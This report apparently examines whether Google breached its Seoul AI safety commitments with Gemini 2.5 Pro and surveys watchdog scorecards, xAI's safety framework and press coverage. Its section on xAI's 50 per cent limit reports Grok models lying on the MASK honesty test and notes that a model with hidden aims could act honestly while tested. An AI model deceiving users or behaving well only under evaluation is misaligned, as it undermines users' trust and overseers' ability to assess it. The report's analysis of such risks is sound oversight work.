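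On its own, that statement could easily lead a reader to think that UK AISI had checked Gemini 2.5 Pro before its public release. But Google also told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the release on 25 March. The outside testers also included Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models; Dreadnode, an AI security company; and Vaultis.

Google had declined to give Fortune this information in April. *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that presented the letter to supporters, highlighted Google's answer as the first confirmation that UK AISI had no pre-release access. The letter gave TIME a reason to raise the question again, so PauseAI can probably claim some credit for the answer, although a reporter obtained it.

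The disclosure partly answered the letter's third demand and left several gaps:

- TIME's report doesn't give a date for UK AISI's access beyond "after" 25 March. That could mean the following day or several months later. If it came before the finished version was ready, Google could argue that the institute had tested the model before its full release, but by then the public was already using it.

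- Google didn't say when Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis did their testing. It is possible that all three had access before 25 March, or that none of them did.

- Fortune had asked in April about the US AI Safety Institute as well as the British one. Google's answers to TIME covered only the British one, even though the United States counts as Google's home government under the Seoul text.

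- Google described what the testers were for in general terms, and didn't publish their findings.

On the other two demands, Google did not define deployment or give a timetable. Its existing policy of publishing a full technical report once per model family, after general availability, is a kind of timetable, but PauseAI was objecting to that policy because it lets a model reach the public long before the full report does.

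Miller drew a lesson for lawmakers. He told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for "real regulation" in their place.

PauseAI UK's letter asked Hassabis for a response and concrete actions. The closest Google has come to a public reply is its statements to TIME and Fortune. In June 2026, ten months after the letter, PauseAI UK's page about it still showed no answer from Hassabis.

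## Did Google break its pledge?

Google probably broke paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments, because for five months after launching Gemini 2.5 Pro it did not tell the public whether any government had tested the model. A breach of paragraph I, on assessing risks before deployment, is much harder to show. The case under paragraph VII, on public transparency, falls in between, and PauseAI hardly used that argument.

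Google denies breaking its commitments but has never answered the accusation clause by clause. Most of the defences below are therefore possible arguments that Google itself has not made.

### What PauseAI said Google had promised

PauseAI accuses Google of "explicitly" breaking paragraph VIII but only the "spirit" of paragraph I, which more or less concedes that Google kept to the wording of paragraph I. The group drew this distinction on its website before the June 2025 protest.

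PauseAI later softened two claims in its publicity for the protest. It had first written that Google promised independent testing before release, and it replaced this with the weaker "as appropriate" wording. It had also written that Google appeared to have violated "all three sets" of commitments (Seoul, the White House and Hiroshima), but changed this to say that Google appeared to have broken the White House and Hiroshima commitments "at least in spirit".

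Google did not promise independent testing before release, so giving UK AISI the model after launch is not strong evidence that the company broke its pledge.

The later version still overstates the pledge by saying that Google promised "full transparency", although paragraph VII lets companies withhold some information. The background paper also shortens paragraph I in a way that hurts Google's case. PauseAI cuts the words "across the AI lifecycle", which are Google's best defence for testing after release. It also cuts "internal and" from "internal and external evaluations", so the sentence appears to cover only external evaluations. PauseAI does mark both cuts and link to the full text.

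### Paragraph I: assessing risks before deployment

The date of deployment matters because the pledge requires a risk assessment before it. The words "as appropriate" in that sentence of paragraph I apply only to assessments before and during training.

PauseAI UK argued in its letter that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". The rest of paragraph I supports this, because a risk assessment should consider the context in which a company deploys the model and its "foreseeable use and misuse". If experimental releases didn't count, a company could reach hundreds of millions of people without the required assessment for as long as it kept the label.

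The reply that a trial release is part of the testing is fair for a small trial, and arguable for the first four days. It does not hold from 29 March, when Google opened the model to everyone.

So the "experimental" release was a deployment, but that proves less than the campaign implied. Google used the label only to explain the missing model card, and it says it tested the model before the launch. If it did, Google kept the core promise in paragraph I, even if deployment began on 25 March.

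In an online discussion of the open letter, one of its defenders said the late report was a problem mainly because it indicated that Google had not tested the model thoroughly before launch. The report could also have been late because Google drafted it slowly or chose to hold the results back until the product was finished. Google's removal of the words "prior to release" from the May model card is a reason for suspicion but not much more.

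Even proof that Google ran those tests late might not show that it broke its pledge, because a poor assessment that relied on the previous model's results could still count.

UK AISI got access late, but testing after release is enough to satisfy the wording of the pledge. The sentence on outside results uses the weak terms "should" and "as appropriate", and it introduces its list of possible evaluators with "such as", so no particular tester has a right to see a model before release. Paragraph I also covers the whole life of a model, so Google can use results that arrive after launch in its later assessments.

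It fits badly with the pledge's purpose, though. Google had given UK AISI earlier generations of Gemini, and it brought in outside testers for this one, so it evidently considered outside testing appropriate. It is hard to see why the results would be worth considering only after the launch, unless Google was in a hurry.

If another outside tester (Apollo Research, Dreadnode or Vaultis) reported before 25 March, Google had outside results in time, and the only remaining complaint is a preference for a government tester. The letter's defender thought it safe to assume that nobody outside Google had early access if UK AISI didn't, but that is a guess, because Google chooses its private testers and can give them access on a different schedule.

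### Paragraph VII: telling the public

PauseAI's complaint about lateness belongs under paragraph VII, but the group filed it under paragraph I, which does not mention publication. PauseAI's background paper does not quote paragraph VII. PauseAI UK mentioned "public transparency" in the letter but based the charge on paragraph VIII.

This was a missed opportunity, because the group has a good argument in paragraph VII. Under that paragraph, companies must be open about how they carry out the earlier paragraphs, including the assessment before deployment. The only two exceptions, for risk and for commercial secrets, don't mention experimental models or unfinished reports.

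Google published its dangerous-capability results on 28 April, so it can hardly claim that they were too risky or too secret to publish in March. If it said that they weren't ready, it would have to explain how it had assessed those risks before launch. Its best answer is that it had finished the tests but not the write-up. That would excuse a delay in the full report, but Google could still have briefly summarized the results in its launch post.

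In Google's favour, paragraph VII sets no deadline. It commits companies to transparency about "implementation", and Google can argue that its published safety framework and full technical report for each family of models provide this. On this reading, a gap of several weeks for one model did not break the pledge.

The online discussion focused on a different phrase, the promise to "publicly report" a model's capabilities and limitations. A critic of the letter, who also criticises AI companies' safety practices, pointed out that this promise has no deadline either, and that the White House pledge to publish reports on significant new models also lacks one.

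Others replied that people naturally take a promise to report as a promise to report in time to be useful, and that the obvious time is when the public gets the model. They argued that a company that knows how people will understand its promise shouldn't adopt a narrower meaning later. One participant thought if Google wanted extra time, it should have asked for it openly when it signed, for example by promising a report within two months of release.

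There was a practical objection to a same-day rule as well. Companies might rush their tests to meet it, and safety staff might have to neglect more important work. A participant who raised this preferred a deadline of one month after release. Google comes out of that test with an awkward result:

| Google's document | Days after the 25 March launch | Days after free access on 29 March |
|---|---|---|
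| Short model card, without dangerous-capability results | 22 | 18 |
| Longer model card, with those results | 34 | 30 |

The best argument that the pledge implies a publication date rests on the Seoul preamble, which lists public reporting among "current best practices". If the more careful developers publish a safety report on release day, release day is arguably the standard. Nobody in the discussion made this argument. TIME treated same-day reports as normal for OpenAI and the late report on its Deep Research tool as an exception.

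However, Nolan and Kahn listed OpenAI's delay beside Google's as evidence that standards were slipping across the industry. It is hard to hold a company to a best practice that its main rivals drop when they are busy. The Seoul text is also narrower than some press accounts suggested. TIME wrote that companies had also pledged to "publicly report" their risk assessments, which the text doesn't say. It does cover capabilities and limitations. Google was advertising the model's capabilities on launch day, and it listed limitations in the short card.

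"Publicly report" therefore implies a reasonable date rather than a fixed one, since a promise to report would be worthless if the company could wait until people had stopped using the model. Three weeks is not obviously unreasonable for a long technical document. The near-total silence about safety during those weeks is harder to defend, because neither exception in paragraph VII covers it.

### Paragraph VIII: explaining the role of outsiders

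The case that Google broke its pledge is strongest under paragraph VIII, in which Google promised to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part, but Google has a better defence than PauseAI acknowledges.

The defence is that companies owe the public a description of their general process, not a separate account of each model. The wording of the Seoul text helps Google here, because paragraph VIII refers to "models and systems" in the plural and to "the process" of assessing them. The same sentence covers outsiders' role in judging a company's safety framework, which applies to the whole company. By contrast, paragraph I uses "that model or system" to refer to one particular model.

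In its answers to the OECD's reporting form, Google said in general terms that it runs evaluations to decide whether a model is ready to move beyond development, and that these focus mainly on known risks. But a description of testing satisfies paragraph VIII only if it also covers who outside the company takes part and what they do.

PauseAI can reply that companies assess risks one model at a time, and outsiders may check one model and not the next. A user then couldn't tell from a general statement that "we work with external experts" whether outsiders had checked the model they were using. The preamble's promise to explain changes of approach strengthens this reply. If Google had given UK AISI earlier Gemini models before release and then stopped, it owed the public an explanation. Nolan and Kahn reported that the institute had received those earlier models, but did not say whether it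 got them before release.

The pledge's wording allows a general explanation, as long as it is accurate for each model and covers any governments that take part. What Google published on Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short even of that standard, because it gave only brief information about private testers, whom it did not name, and none about governments.

In August, Google told TIME that UK AISI had tested the model. Its earlier public account therefore left out a government's role, unless the institute received the model only that summer. In that case, the pledge's words "if at all" apply, and Google should have said publicly that no government had tested the model yet.

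Paragraph VIII has no exceptions for risk or commercial secrecy, unlike paragraph VII. Google could point to the heading above both paragraphs, under which companies are to be "appropriately transparent", but that is a weak reason to withhold a yes or no. It could also argue that its August statement met the commitment, since the commitment has no deadline. That reading would make the promise nearly meaningless, because Google gave the answer five months after the launch, to a reporter who had asked about a letter accusing it of a breach.

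PauseAI makes too much of Google's refusal to answer reporters. Companies did not promise at Seoul to answer journalists, so the refusal matters mainly because it suggests that Google had no published answer to point to.

### A critic who partly came round

The critic in the online discussion also objected that Google was a strange target because it was at worst the third-best company at publishing test results, with Meta and xAI far behind. The letter's supporters pointed to Google DeepMind's London base and answered that Meta and xAI already had poor reputations for safety, so people would learn something new from a campaign exposing Google. Both sides have a point about tactics, but neither argument affects whether Google kept its promise.

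The critic also objected that a public release is the wrong moment to demand information, because most of the danger comes from models that companies use internally before anyone else sees them. That may well be right, and if so, the companies should have promised something better at Seoul. But it doesn't excuse Google from keeping the promise it made.

After a supporter pointed to PauseAI's background paper, the critic apologised for objecting before reading everything and agreed that, on balance, Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5. The critic didn't say which paragraph had convinced them, and added that perhaps these particular commitments weren't very important to them.

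### Verdicts

| Paragraph | Did Google break it? | Confidence | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, assessing risks before deployment | Not on the available evidence, although late access for UK AISI goes against the purpose | Moderate | Dates showing that Google had made no real assessment by 25 March |
| VII, public transparency | Probably, by publishing almost nothing on safety for three weeks; the missing deadline protects the later, fuller report | Low | Evidence that Google had published the essentials elsewhere at launch |
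| VIII, explaining the role of outsiders | Yes, from the launch until at least August 2025 | Fairly high | An earlier public statement by Google that accurately covered governments' part in testing its models |

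## What have watchdogs found about the other companies that signed?

Judging Google's handling of one model took a close reading of three paragraphs and a five-month timeline. Doing the same for every company that signed the Seoul commitments would be impractical, so watchdog groups use scorecards that compare the companies on the same questions.

To make a scorecard, a group breaks the pledge into items that an outsider can check in public documents, such as whether a company has published a safety framework and whether the framework contains thresholds. Researchers then mark each company on every item and publish the marks together. A company that publishes nothing normally gives reporters little to write about, but on a scorecard its silence counts against it. Readers can also see which company came last without having read the Seoul text. However, the marks depend on a lot of judgement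 that readers don't see, because someone has to decide how much each item is worth.

### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors technology companies, launched its Seoul Commitment Tracker as the February 2025 deadline for safety frameworks arrived. The tracker covered the sixteen original signatories. The Midas Project compared each company's published policy with the components of the promise. It graded the quality of the written commitments and, where it had evidence, whether the company had carried them out.

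Ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, fell short on at least one component. Six received an F, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-.

Six companies therefore kept every part of the promise, and none of them got better than a B-. The grades measure a framework's quality as well as its existence, and the Seoul text leaves much of that quality up to the company. For example, the Midas Project found vague risk thresholds across all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. That is a fair criticism of the frameworks, but it doesn't show that the companies broke their promise.

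Some of the published frameworks had escape clauses that are not in the Seoul text. Meta promised to protect a dangerous model from theft only as far as this was "commercially practicable". Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Reasonable graders could easily disagree about how heavily to penalise a company for such wording.

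When Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's director, launched the tracker, he told readers "Don't take the grades too seriously" and asked them to treat it as one opinionated view of the policies. The press release of 19 February announced the grades without this warning. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency ITU, cites the tracker.

### A list without grades

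METR avoids the problem by not grading the companies. Its index of safety frameworks separates the signatories that have published one from those that haven't, and METR says that listing a document is not an endorsement.

In a 2025 version of the list, eleven of the twenty signatories had published a framework and seven had not. The other two were harder to classify because IBM had summarised its existing practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

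By December 2025 Nvidia had also published a framework, bringing the total to twelve, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). That left eight signatories without one ten months after the deadline. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counted eight without one in November, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai).

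These are the clearest breaches any watchdog has found, because the promise had a deadline and anyone can see that the documents are missing. Some of the eight companies might reply that they no longer build frontier models, the only models the Seoul text covers. Even so, it is odd that the most visible campaigns have been against Google and xAI, which did publish frameworks.

METR counted xAI's policy as published, with the word "draft" beside it, while The Midas Project put xAI among the companies that had failed. Both entries are accurate because they use different criteria. METR's list doesn't assess whether a framework is good or whether the company follows it.

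In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the research non-profit SaferAI scored the quality of the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The median score was about 18 per cent, and a company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54 per cent. SaferAI also found many commitments so vague that outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept them.

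### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group focused on AI risk, grades a much wider range of conduct. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas.

The institute's staff gathered evidence until 3 June, mostly from model cards, company policies, research papers and news reports. They also sent each company 35 questions about topics companies seldom disclose, such as outside testing and the treatment of whistleblowers. Reviewers then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each of the six areas, then averaged those results to get an overall grade.

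Five of the nine companies answered the questions. xAI failed to do so for the first time since the first edition.

| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments? | Overall grade (score) | Grade for safety framework | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ (2.66) | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | C (2.01) | C | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | D+ (1.32) | C- | Yes |
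| Z.ai | Yes, as Zhipu.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- (0.87) | D- | No |
| xAI | Yes | F (0.65) | D | No |
| DeepSeek | No | F (0.47) | F | No |
| Mistral AI | Yes | F (0.33) | F | No |

Google DeepMind ranked third, roughly where the critic of PauseAI's letter had placed it. The reviewers also found that the top four companies had weakened earlier pledges to pause development.

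The Index covers the Seoul commitments only lightly, since just one of its 37 indicators concerns them and two of the nine companies never signed. Z.ai promised a safety framework and still has not published one, yet it finished two places above xAI, which has published several versions. The institute attributes Z.ai's rating largely to the Chinese regulations it operates under.

### xAI's draft and its missing report

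xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had only a draft to show when the Seoul deadline arrived in February 2025. The draft was eight pages long, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*. It applied only to unspecified future models "not currently in development", and xAI did not explain how it would choose or carry out protections, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported.

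xAI wrote in the draft that it planned to release an updated version within three months. That gave it until 10 May, and The Midas Project publicly pointed out when the date passed without one. The May date was xAI's own, so missing it broke no separate Seoul promise. The Seoul deadline had already gone, and a draft that covered none of the company's current models hardly met it.

In July xAI released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without any safety report. The company did not answer Fortune's questions about whether a report existed or would follow (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, posted on X that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the lack of reporting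 "reckless".

Nolan cited the Seoul commitments as the standard for xAI, because the company had not publicly agreed to the White House commitments of 2023. The complaint belongs under paragraph VII, like the one about Google's late report. xAI's silence was worse than Google's, because Google had told reporters that a report was coming.

TIME wrote on 29 August, in its article about PauseAI's letter to Google, that xAI had still not published a safety report for Grok 4. This was out of date, because xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, says that xAI edited the card on 21 or 22 August, so it was online by then. Grok 4 had been public for about six weeks, whereas Google had taken 34 days to publish its dangerous-capability results for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

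xAI reported alarming abilities alongside low overall risk. On a test of practical virology, the version of Grok 4 on its website scored 71 per cent, against 22 per cent for human experts. xAI wrote that it had added filters for questions about biological and chemical weapons, and that the model now answered almost none of the harmful requests in its tests.

Those results describe the model in August, so they can't show what safeguards were in place in July. AI Lab Watch found that Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards at launch. The blog reported that even a week after the card came out, the model complied with a plain request for instructions for making sarin, a nerve agent. It began to refuse soon afterwards.

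xAI's edit to the card also removed the kind of explanation that paragraph VIII of the Seoul text asks for. The card had at first named UK AISI as the outside body that tested Grok 4's hacking abilities. xAI deleted the name within two days without announcing the change, but kept the claim that "third-party testing" had found the model less capable than a human professional. Nobody outside xAI and the institute seems to know why xAI deleted the name.

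### The 50 per cent limit

xAI published its fuller framework in the same week as the Grok 4 card. It set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, and it had to lie in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a test of honesty.

MASK has 1,000 questions. Testers first ask the model about a fact in a situation where lying would be useful, then ask about it neutrally to find out what the model believes. They count a lie when the first answer contradicts that belief. In one case, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

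The limit is more generous than it sounds, because evasions and refusals don't count as lies. Grok 2, an older model, lied in 63 per cent of cases and answered honestly in only 14 per cent. A model could therefore pass the test while answering honestly in only a small minority of cases.

Grok 4 passed with a dishonesty rate of 43 per cent, but xAI's next model did not pass. On 28 August the company released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI releases agentic coding model aimed at high speed* (2025) described as quick and cheap. Its dishonesty rate was 71.9 per cent, according to results AI Lab Watch found in xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025).

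xAI did not acknowledge that this was over the limit. It gave two reasons for thinking the release safe. The model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4, and xAI did not expect people to use it widely as a general-purpose assistant. AI Lab Watch answered that xAI had set the limit without any exception for a model's abilities or uses. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, The Midas Project's account of several such cases, added that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with coding models, because they take actions on a user's behalf.

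This is the strongest case any watchdog has made under paragraph IV, which covers models that cross a threshold, because xAI had published both its limit and a score plainly over it.

xAI could argue, perhaps correctly, that paragraph IV is about severe risks and that a programming tool with a poor honesty score doesn't pose one. But xAI itself had chosen the score as its measure of acceptable risk, and it released the model without changing the rule.

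This breach was the easiest to prove, but it probably made little difference to anyone's safety because the threshold was one of the least useful. AI Lab Watch considers MASK almost irrelevant to the danger xAI used it to guard against, because a model with hidden aims could behave honestly during testing to win its developers' trust.

It happened again in September with Grok 4 Fast, which Gallagher doesn't mention. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) advertises an option to get faster replies by skipping reasoning, the step in which a model works through a problem before answering. Microsoft's product page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives a dishonesty rate of 47 per cent with reasoning and 63 per cent without it. The model therefore exceeded the limit only when it skipped reasoning.

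In November xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent, just under the limit. The company might have trained the model to be more honest, or it might have worked on the score until the model passed. The score alone isn't enough to tell which.

In December xAI (2025) replaced the framework with a new one written to comply with a Californian law. xAI kept the 50 per cent limit but also wrote that the benefits of a release may outweigh "the risks identified by a particular benchmark", which would give it a reason to release a model that fails a benchmark.

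xAI has published model cards regularly since August 2025. It still revises them after release. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), dated 12 August, has a list of changes made five days later, including corrected MASK results. This time xAI announced the changes in the card itself.

### The letter to SpaceX investors

In 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, was preparing to sell shares to the public after buying xAI. Former OpenAI staff and several non-profits wrote to potential investors, asking them to weigh the risks that came with xAI.

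Guidelight AI Standards, a non-profit founded by former OpenAI employees Steven Adler and Page Hedley, helped write the letter, according to WIRED. The Midas Project, Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology also signed. According to JBizNews' *AI Safety Coalition Urges SpaceX Investors To Weigh xAI Risks*, the groups argued in the letter that investors "need more information to reasonably price" SpaceX's AI business, and mentioned reports that SpaceX hoped to raise up to $75 billion.

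Share sales give campaigners an opening that they lack with a private AI developer, because the company needs the goodwill of outside investors at a particular moment. The letter argued that xAI's poor safety record could affect how investors saw the combined company. That argument doesn't depend on a broken pledge, and it is unclear whether the letter cites the Seoul commitments.

### Disputed cases at OpenAI and Google

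The Midas Project now runs a website, Watchtower, that tracks changes to company safety policies and possible breaches of them. Gallagher's cases against OpenAI and Google are less clear than the one against xAI, because each depends on a disputed reading or an inference.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework this rating required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods. OpenAI conceded that it had no robust way to test for that ability.

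Adler and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the wording was unambiguous. If they are right, OpenAI breached paragraph IV by releasing a model without protections that its own policy required. OpenAI could instead have changed the policy beforehand and explained why, as the Seoul preamble allows.

Google's case concerned its 12 February 2026 update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance".

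When The Midas Project asked about this, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further safety evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. Gallagher infers that the public had been using the new model throughout that week while Google cited tests of the older one.

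The inference is plausible, but Google has not confirmed it. If Google did run the extra evaluations before the update, the complaint is only about late publication, as it largely was with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Problems with the scorecards

The AI Safety Index looks more precise than it is. Reviewers could weight the indicators within each area as they liked, and the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential. OpenAI dropped from a C+ in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, to a C in the July edition. Its score of 2.28 was 0.02 short of a C+, so one reviewer raising it by a full letter grade in one of the six areas would probably have reversed the drop. xAI missed a D- by 0.05.

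The institute also concedes that it relies mainly on what companies choose to publish and has to assume their reports are truthful. It often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that is merely secretive. This matters less for judging transparency promises, since a secretive company breaks those anyway.

The graders have a stake in the results too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share those concerns. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely, so a company can lose marks simply for disagreeing with the institute about policy.

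The institute says it chose reviewers who had no conflicts of interest. One of them is Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, which signed the letter warning investors about xAI. Nobody outside the institute can tell whether or how she graded xAI. Her views may have made no difference, since the other evidence against xAI is strong, but a company with a low grade could reasonably object.

The scorecards also share material. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks and some of the evidence from SaferAI, and it uses AI Lab Watch's records of companies' safety research. Adler, whom Gallagher cites against OpenAI, co-founded the group that, with The Midas Project, wrote to SpaceX's investors. Bad marks for the same company on several scorecards are therefore weaker evidence than if the groups had worked separately.

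Mistral AI, which came last, told Axios that the Index penalises companies that release open models. Customers can download these models and add the safety controls they need, so Mistral argues that customers should decide what is safe, rather than a few developers working in private. That's a reasonable objection to some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had no safety framework, since Meta also released open models and had published one.

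Scorecards go out of date quickly. The Midas Project's count of ten companies out of sixteen reflects the situation in February 2025, before xAI published its fuller framework, so quoting it as current ignores later compliance. Even the July 2026 Index used evidence that was already a month old.

The watchdogs also make ordinary mistakes. Gallagher writes that xAI's August framework came six months after its "self-imposed deadline" for the Seoul commitments, but it was six months late by the Seoul deadline and about three months late by xAI's own. She also calls Grok 4.1 Thinking's 49 per cent an "honesty rate", when it must be the rate of dishonesty.

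## Did the campaigns change press coverage?

Reporters were accusing AI companies of breaking safety promises well before PauseAI protested about one. The first big story of this kind came out before the Seoul summit.

### Politico and the Bletchley promise

In late April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not given UK AISI their models before release. According to a newsletter summary by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that works on AI risk, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share their models in time, and only Google DeepMind had done so. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to follow American rules. Other people at the companies worried that testing might leak trade secrets or delay releases.

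Google looks worse in hindsight for having been the exception because, if Politico was right, it had given UK AISI pre-release access by early 2024 but did not do so for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Rishi Sunak had announced that governments and companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released", but readers of the newsletter soon noticed that nobody could produce a document in which a company agreed to do so. One commenter suspected that Politico had got the promise wrong. Another thought the companies had probably made a verbal agreement and broken its spirit, since none had denied it when Politico asked. The Center for AI Safety then rewrote its opening paragraph to describe the evidence more clearly.

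Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments the following month, which gave journalists some wording to quote.

### Who accused Google first

*Google breaks its promises*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, seems to be the earliest accusation to quote the Seoul text against Gemini 2.5 Pro. It came out around 28 March 2025, three days after the model's launch. The writer called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and argued that, when companies regulate themselves, outsiders can enforce good practice only if they can see what a company has done. Google DeepMind had not replied to a request for comment by publication.

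TechCrunch followed on 3 April with Google's explanation that the model was "experimental", and Fortune reported on 9 April that the question about government testers had gone unanswered. By then reporters had published almost everything PauseAI would later use, including the suggestion that Google's silence might break paragraph VIII. Nolan and Kahn had also quoted Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who said nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety afterwards. The Bishop of Oxford made a similar comparison when he signed PauseAI's letter in August.

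The timeline in PauseAI's background paper runs into June, so the group finished it at least seven weeks after the Fortune story. Its entries for 3 and 9 April link to TechCrunch and Fortune, and most of the others link to Google's own announcements and safety documents. PauseAI was open about relying on the press, and PauseAI UK also mentioned the journalists' questions in its letter. Without Fortune's questions about government testing, PauseAI's case under paragraph VIII would have been much weaker.

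PauseAI's own contribution was to shift the focus of coverage to the Seoul commitments. Earlier stories in Transformer and Fortune had led with the promises Google made to the White House in 2023 and treated Seoul as a further example. In their stories about the August letter, TIME didn't mention the White House promises and Fortune mentioned them only in passing. This was a modest change, because a story about a letter on the Seoul commitments will naturally begin with them.

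### What each campaign put in the news

Reporters covered three campaign actions: The Midas Project's notice that xAI had missed its own deadline, PauseAI's June demonstration and the August letter. The letter got the widest coverage. After TIME and Fortune reported on it, the subscription regulatory news service MLex published *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025), and the Indian telecoms site Telecomlive ran a short item, *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety pledge in UK*.

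| Campaign | Outlet | Date | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice on xAI | TechCrunch | May 2025 | xAI had missed the deadline, as The Midas Project had noticed |
| Notice on xAI | Dataconomy (Çelebi) | 14 May 2025 | Nothing about the deadline itself |
| Demonstration | Business Insider | On or soon after 30 June 2025 | The protest, with an estimate of the crowd |
| Demonstration | Islington Tribune (Loubser) | 4 July 2025 | A general statement from Google about testing |
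| Letter | TIME | 29 August 2025 | UK AISI received the model only after its release; the names of three other testers |
| Letter | Fortune (Nolan) | 29 August 2025 | Comparisons with Meta and OpenAI |
| Letter | MLex | 1 September 2025 | The letter itself, for subscribers |
| Letter | Telecomlive | Undated | Nothing |

The list is probably incomplete, since small outlets and blogs are easy to miss. It leaves out reprinted press releases, such as the Journal of Cyber Policy's copy of The Midas Project's February 2025 release about its Seoul tracker.

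Only TIME got a company to disclose something important that it had kept from the public. Nolan's Fortune story, published the same day, quoted Google's assurance about UK AISI but did not mention that the institute got the model only after the launch.

It is unclear how much PauseAI contributed to TIME's discovery. Reporters can get this sort of information without a campaign. OpenAI, for example, had told Transformer something about its safety tests for Deep Research when the newsletter asked. Google may also have found the question easier to answer by August, since the fuss over the launch had died down and the outside testers had presumably done some work. But Google had not replied to Transformer, had avoided Fortune's question and had declined to comment to Business Insider. It gave a proper answer only when TIME had a letter from sixty politicians. The letter probably explains why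 Google answered, or at least why it answered then.

The Midas Project has a stronger claim to have changed coverage of xAI. The company had set the 10 May deadline in its own draft policy, and a reporter would have had to read the draft in February and remember the date three months later. A group that monitors these policies full time is much more likely to notice a missed deadline.

### Errors in the coverage

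TIME and Fortune both wrote that the companies signed the Seoul commitments in February 2024, but the summit was in May. Nolan, who wrote the Fortune story, may have taken the wrong date from TIME, since she had given the right month in her Grok 4 story six weeks earlier and PauseAI UK's letter says only "2024". Both stories also wrongly say that companies had promised to "publicly report" their risk assessments. Telecomlive repeated the February date and wrote that "over half a dozen" lawmakers had signed the letter, though its own headline put the number at more than sixty.

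These repeated mistakes suggest that outlets were partly copying one another. Of the four stories about the letter, only TIME's clearly included new reporting on Google's testing.

Coverage of xAI contained a similar error. Çelebi wrote that xAI released its draft at the Seoul summit "in February", and TechCrunch made the same mistake. xAI published the draft in February 2025, nine months after Seoul, when the Seoul deadline fell at the Paris summit. That deadline may also explain why TIME thought of February.

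Accounts differ even more on when Google agreed to the G7's Hiroshima code. In their April article, Nolan and Kahn write that Google agreed to it after a meeting in October 2023, but they also quote Kevin Bankston saying that the companies agreed to it in 2024. PauseAI told its protesters that Google had signed in 2025.

None of this affects whether Google kept its word, but two other errors do, and both helped the campaigners:

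- Loubser told Islington Tribune readers that the Seoul promises included "full transparency". This was PauseAI's own exaggeration.

- In Fortune's August story, Google goes straight from a short model card in April to a longer report in late June. Nolan left out the much fuller card of 28 April, as PauseAI UK had in its letter, whereas TIME described it correctly.

### Did reporters keep mentioning Seoul?

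If the campaigns had a lasting effect, reporters should have kept citing the Seoul commitments even when there was no letter or protest to cover. A good test would be to count mentions of the commitments in stories about every major model release before and after the campaigns, but nobody seems to have published such a count.

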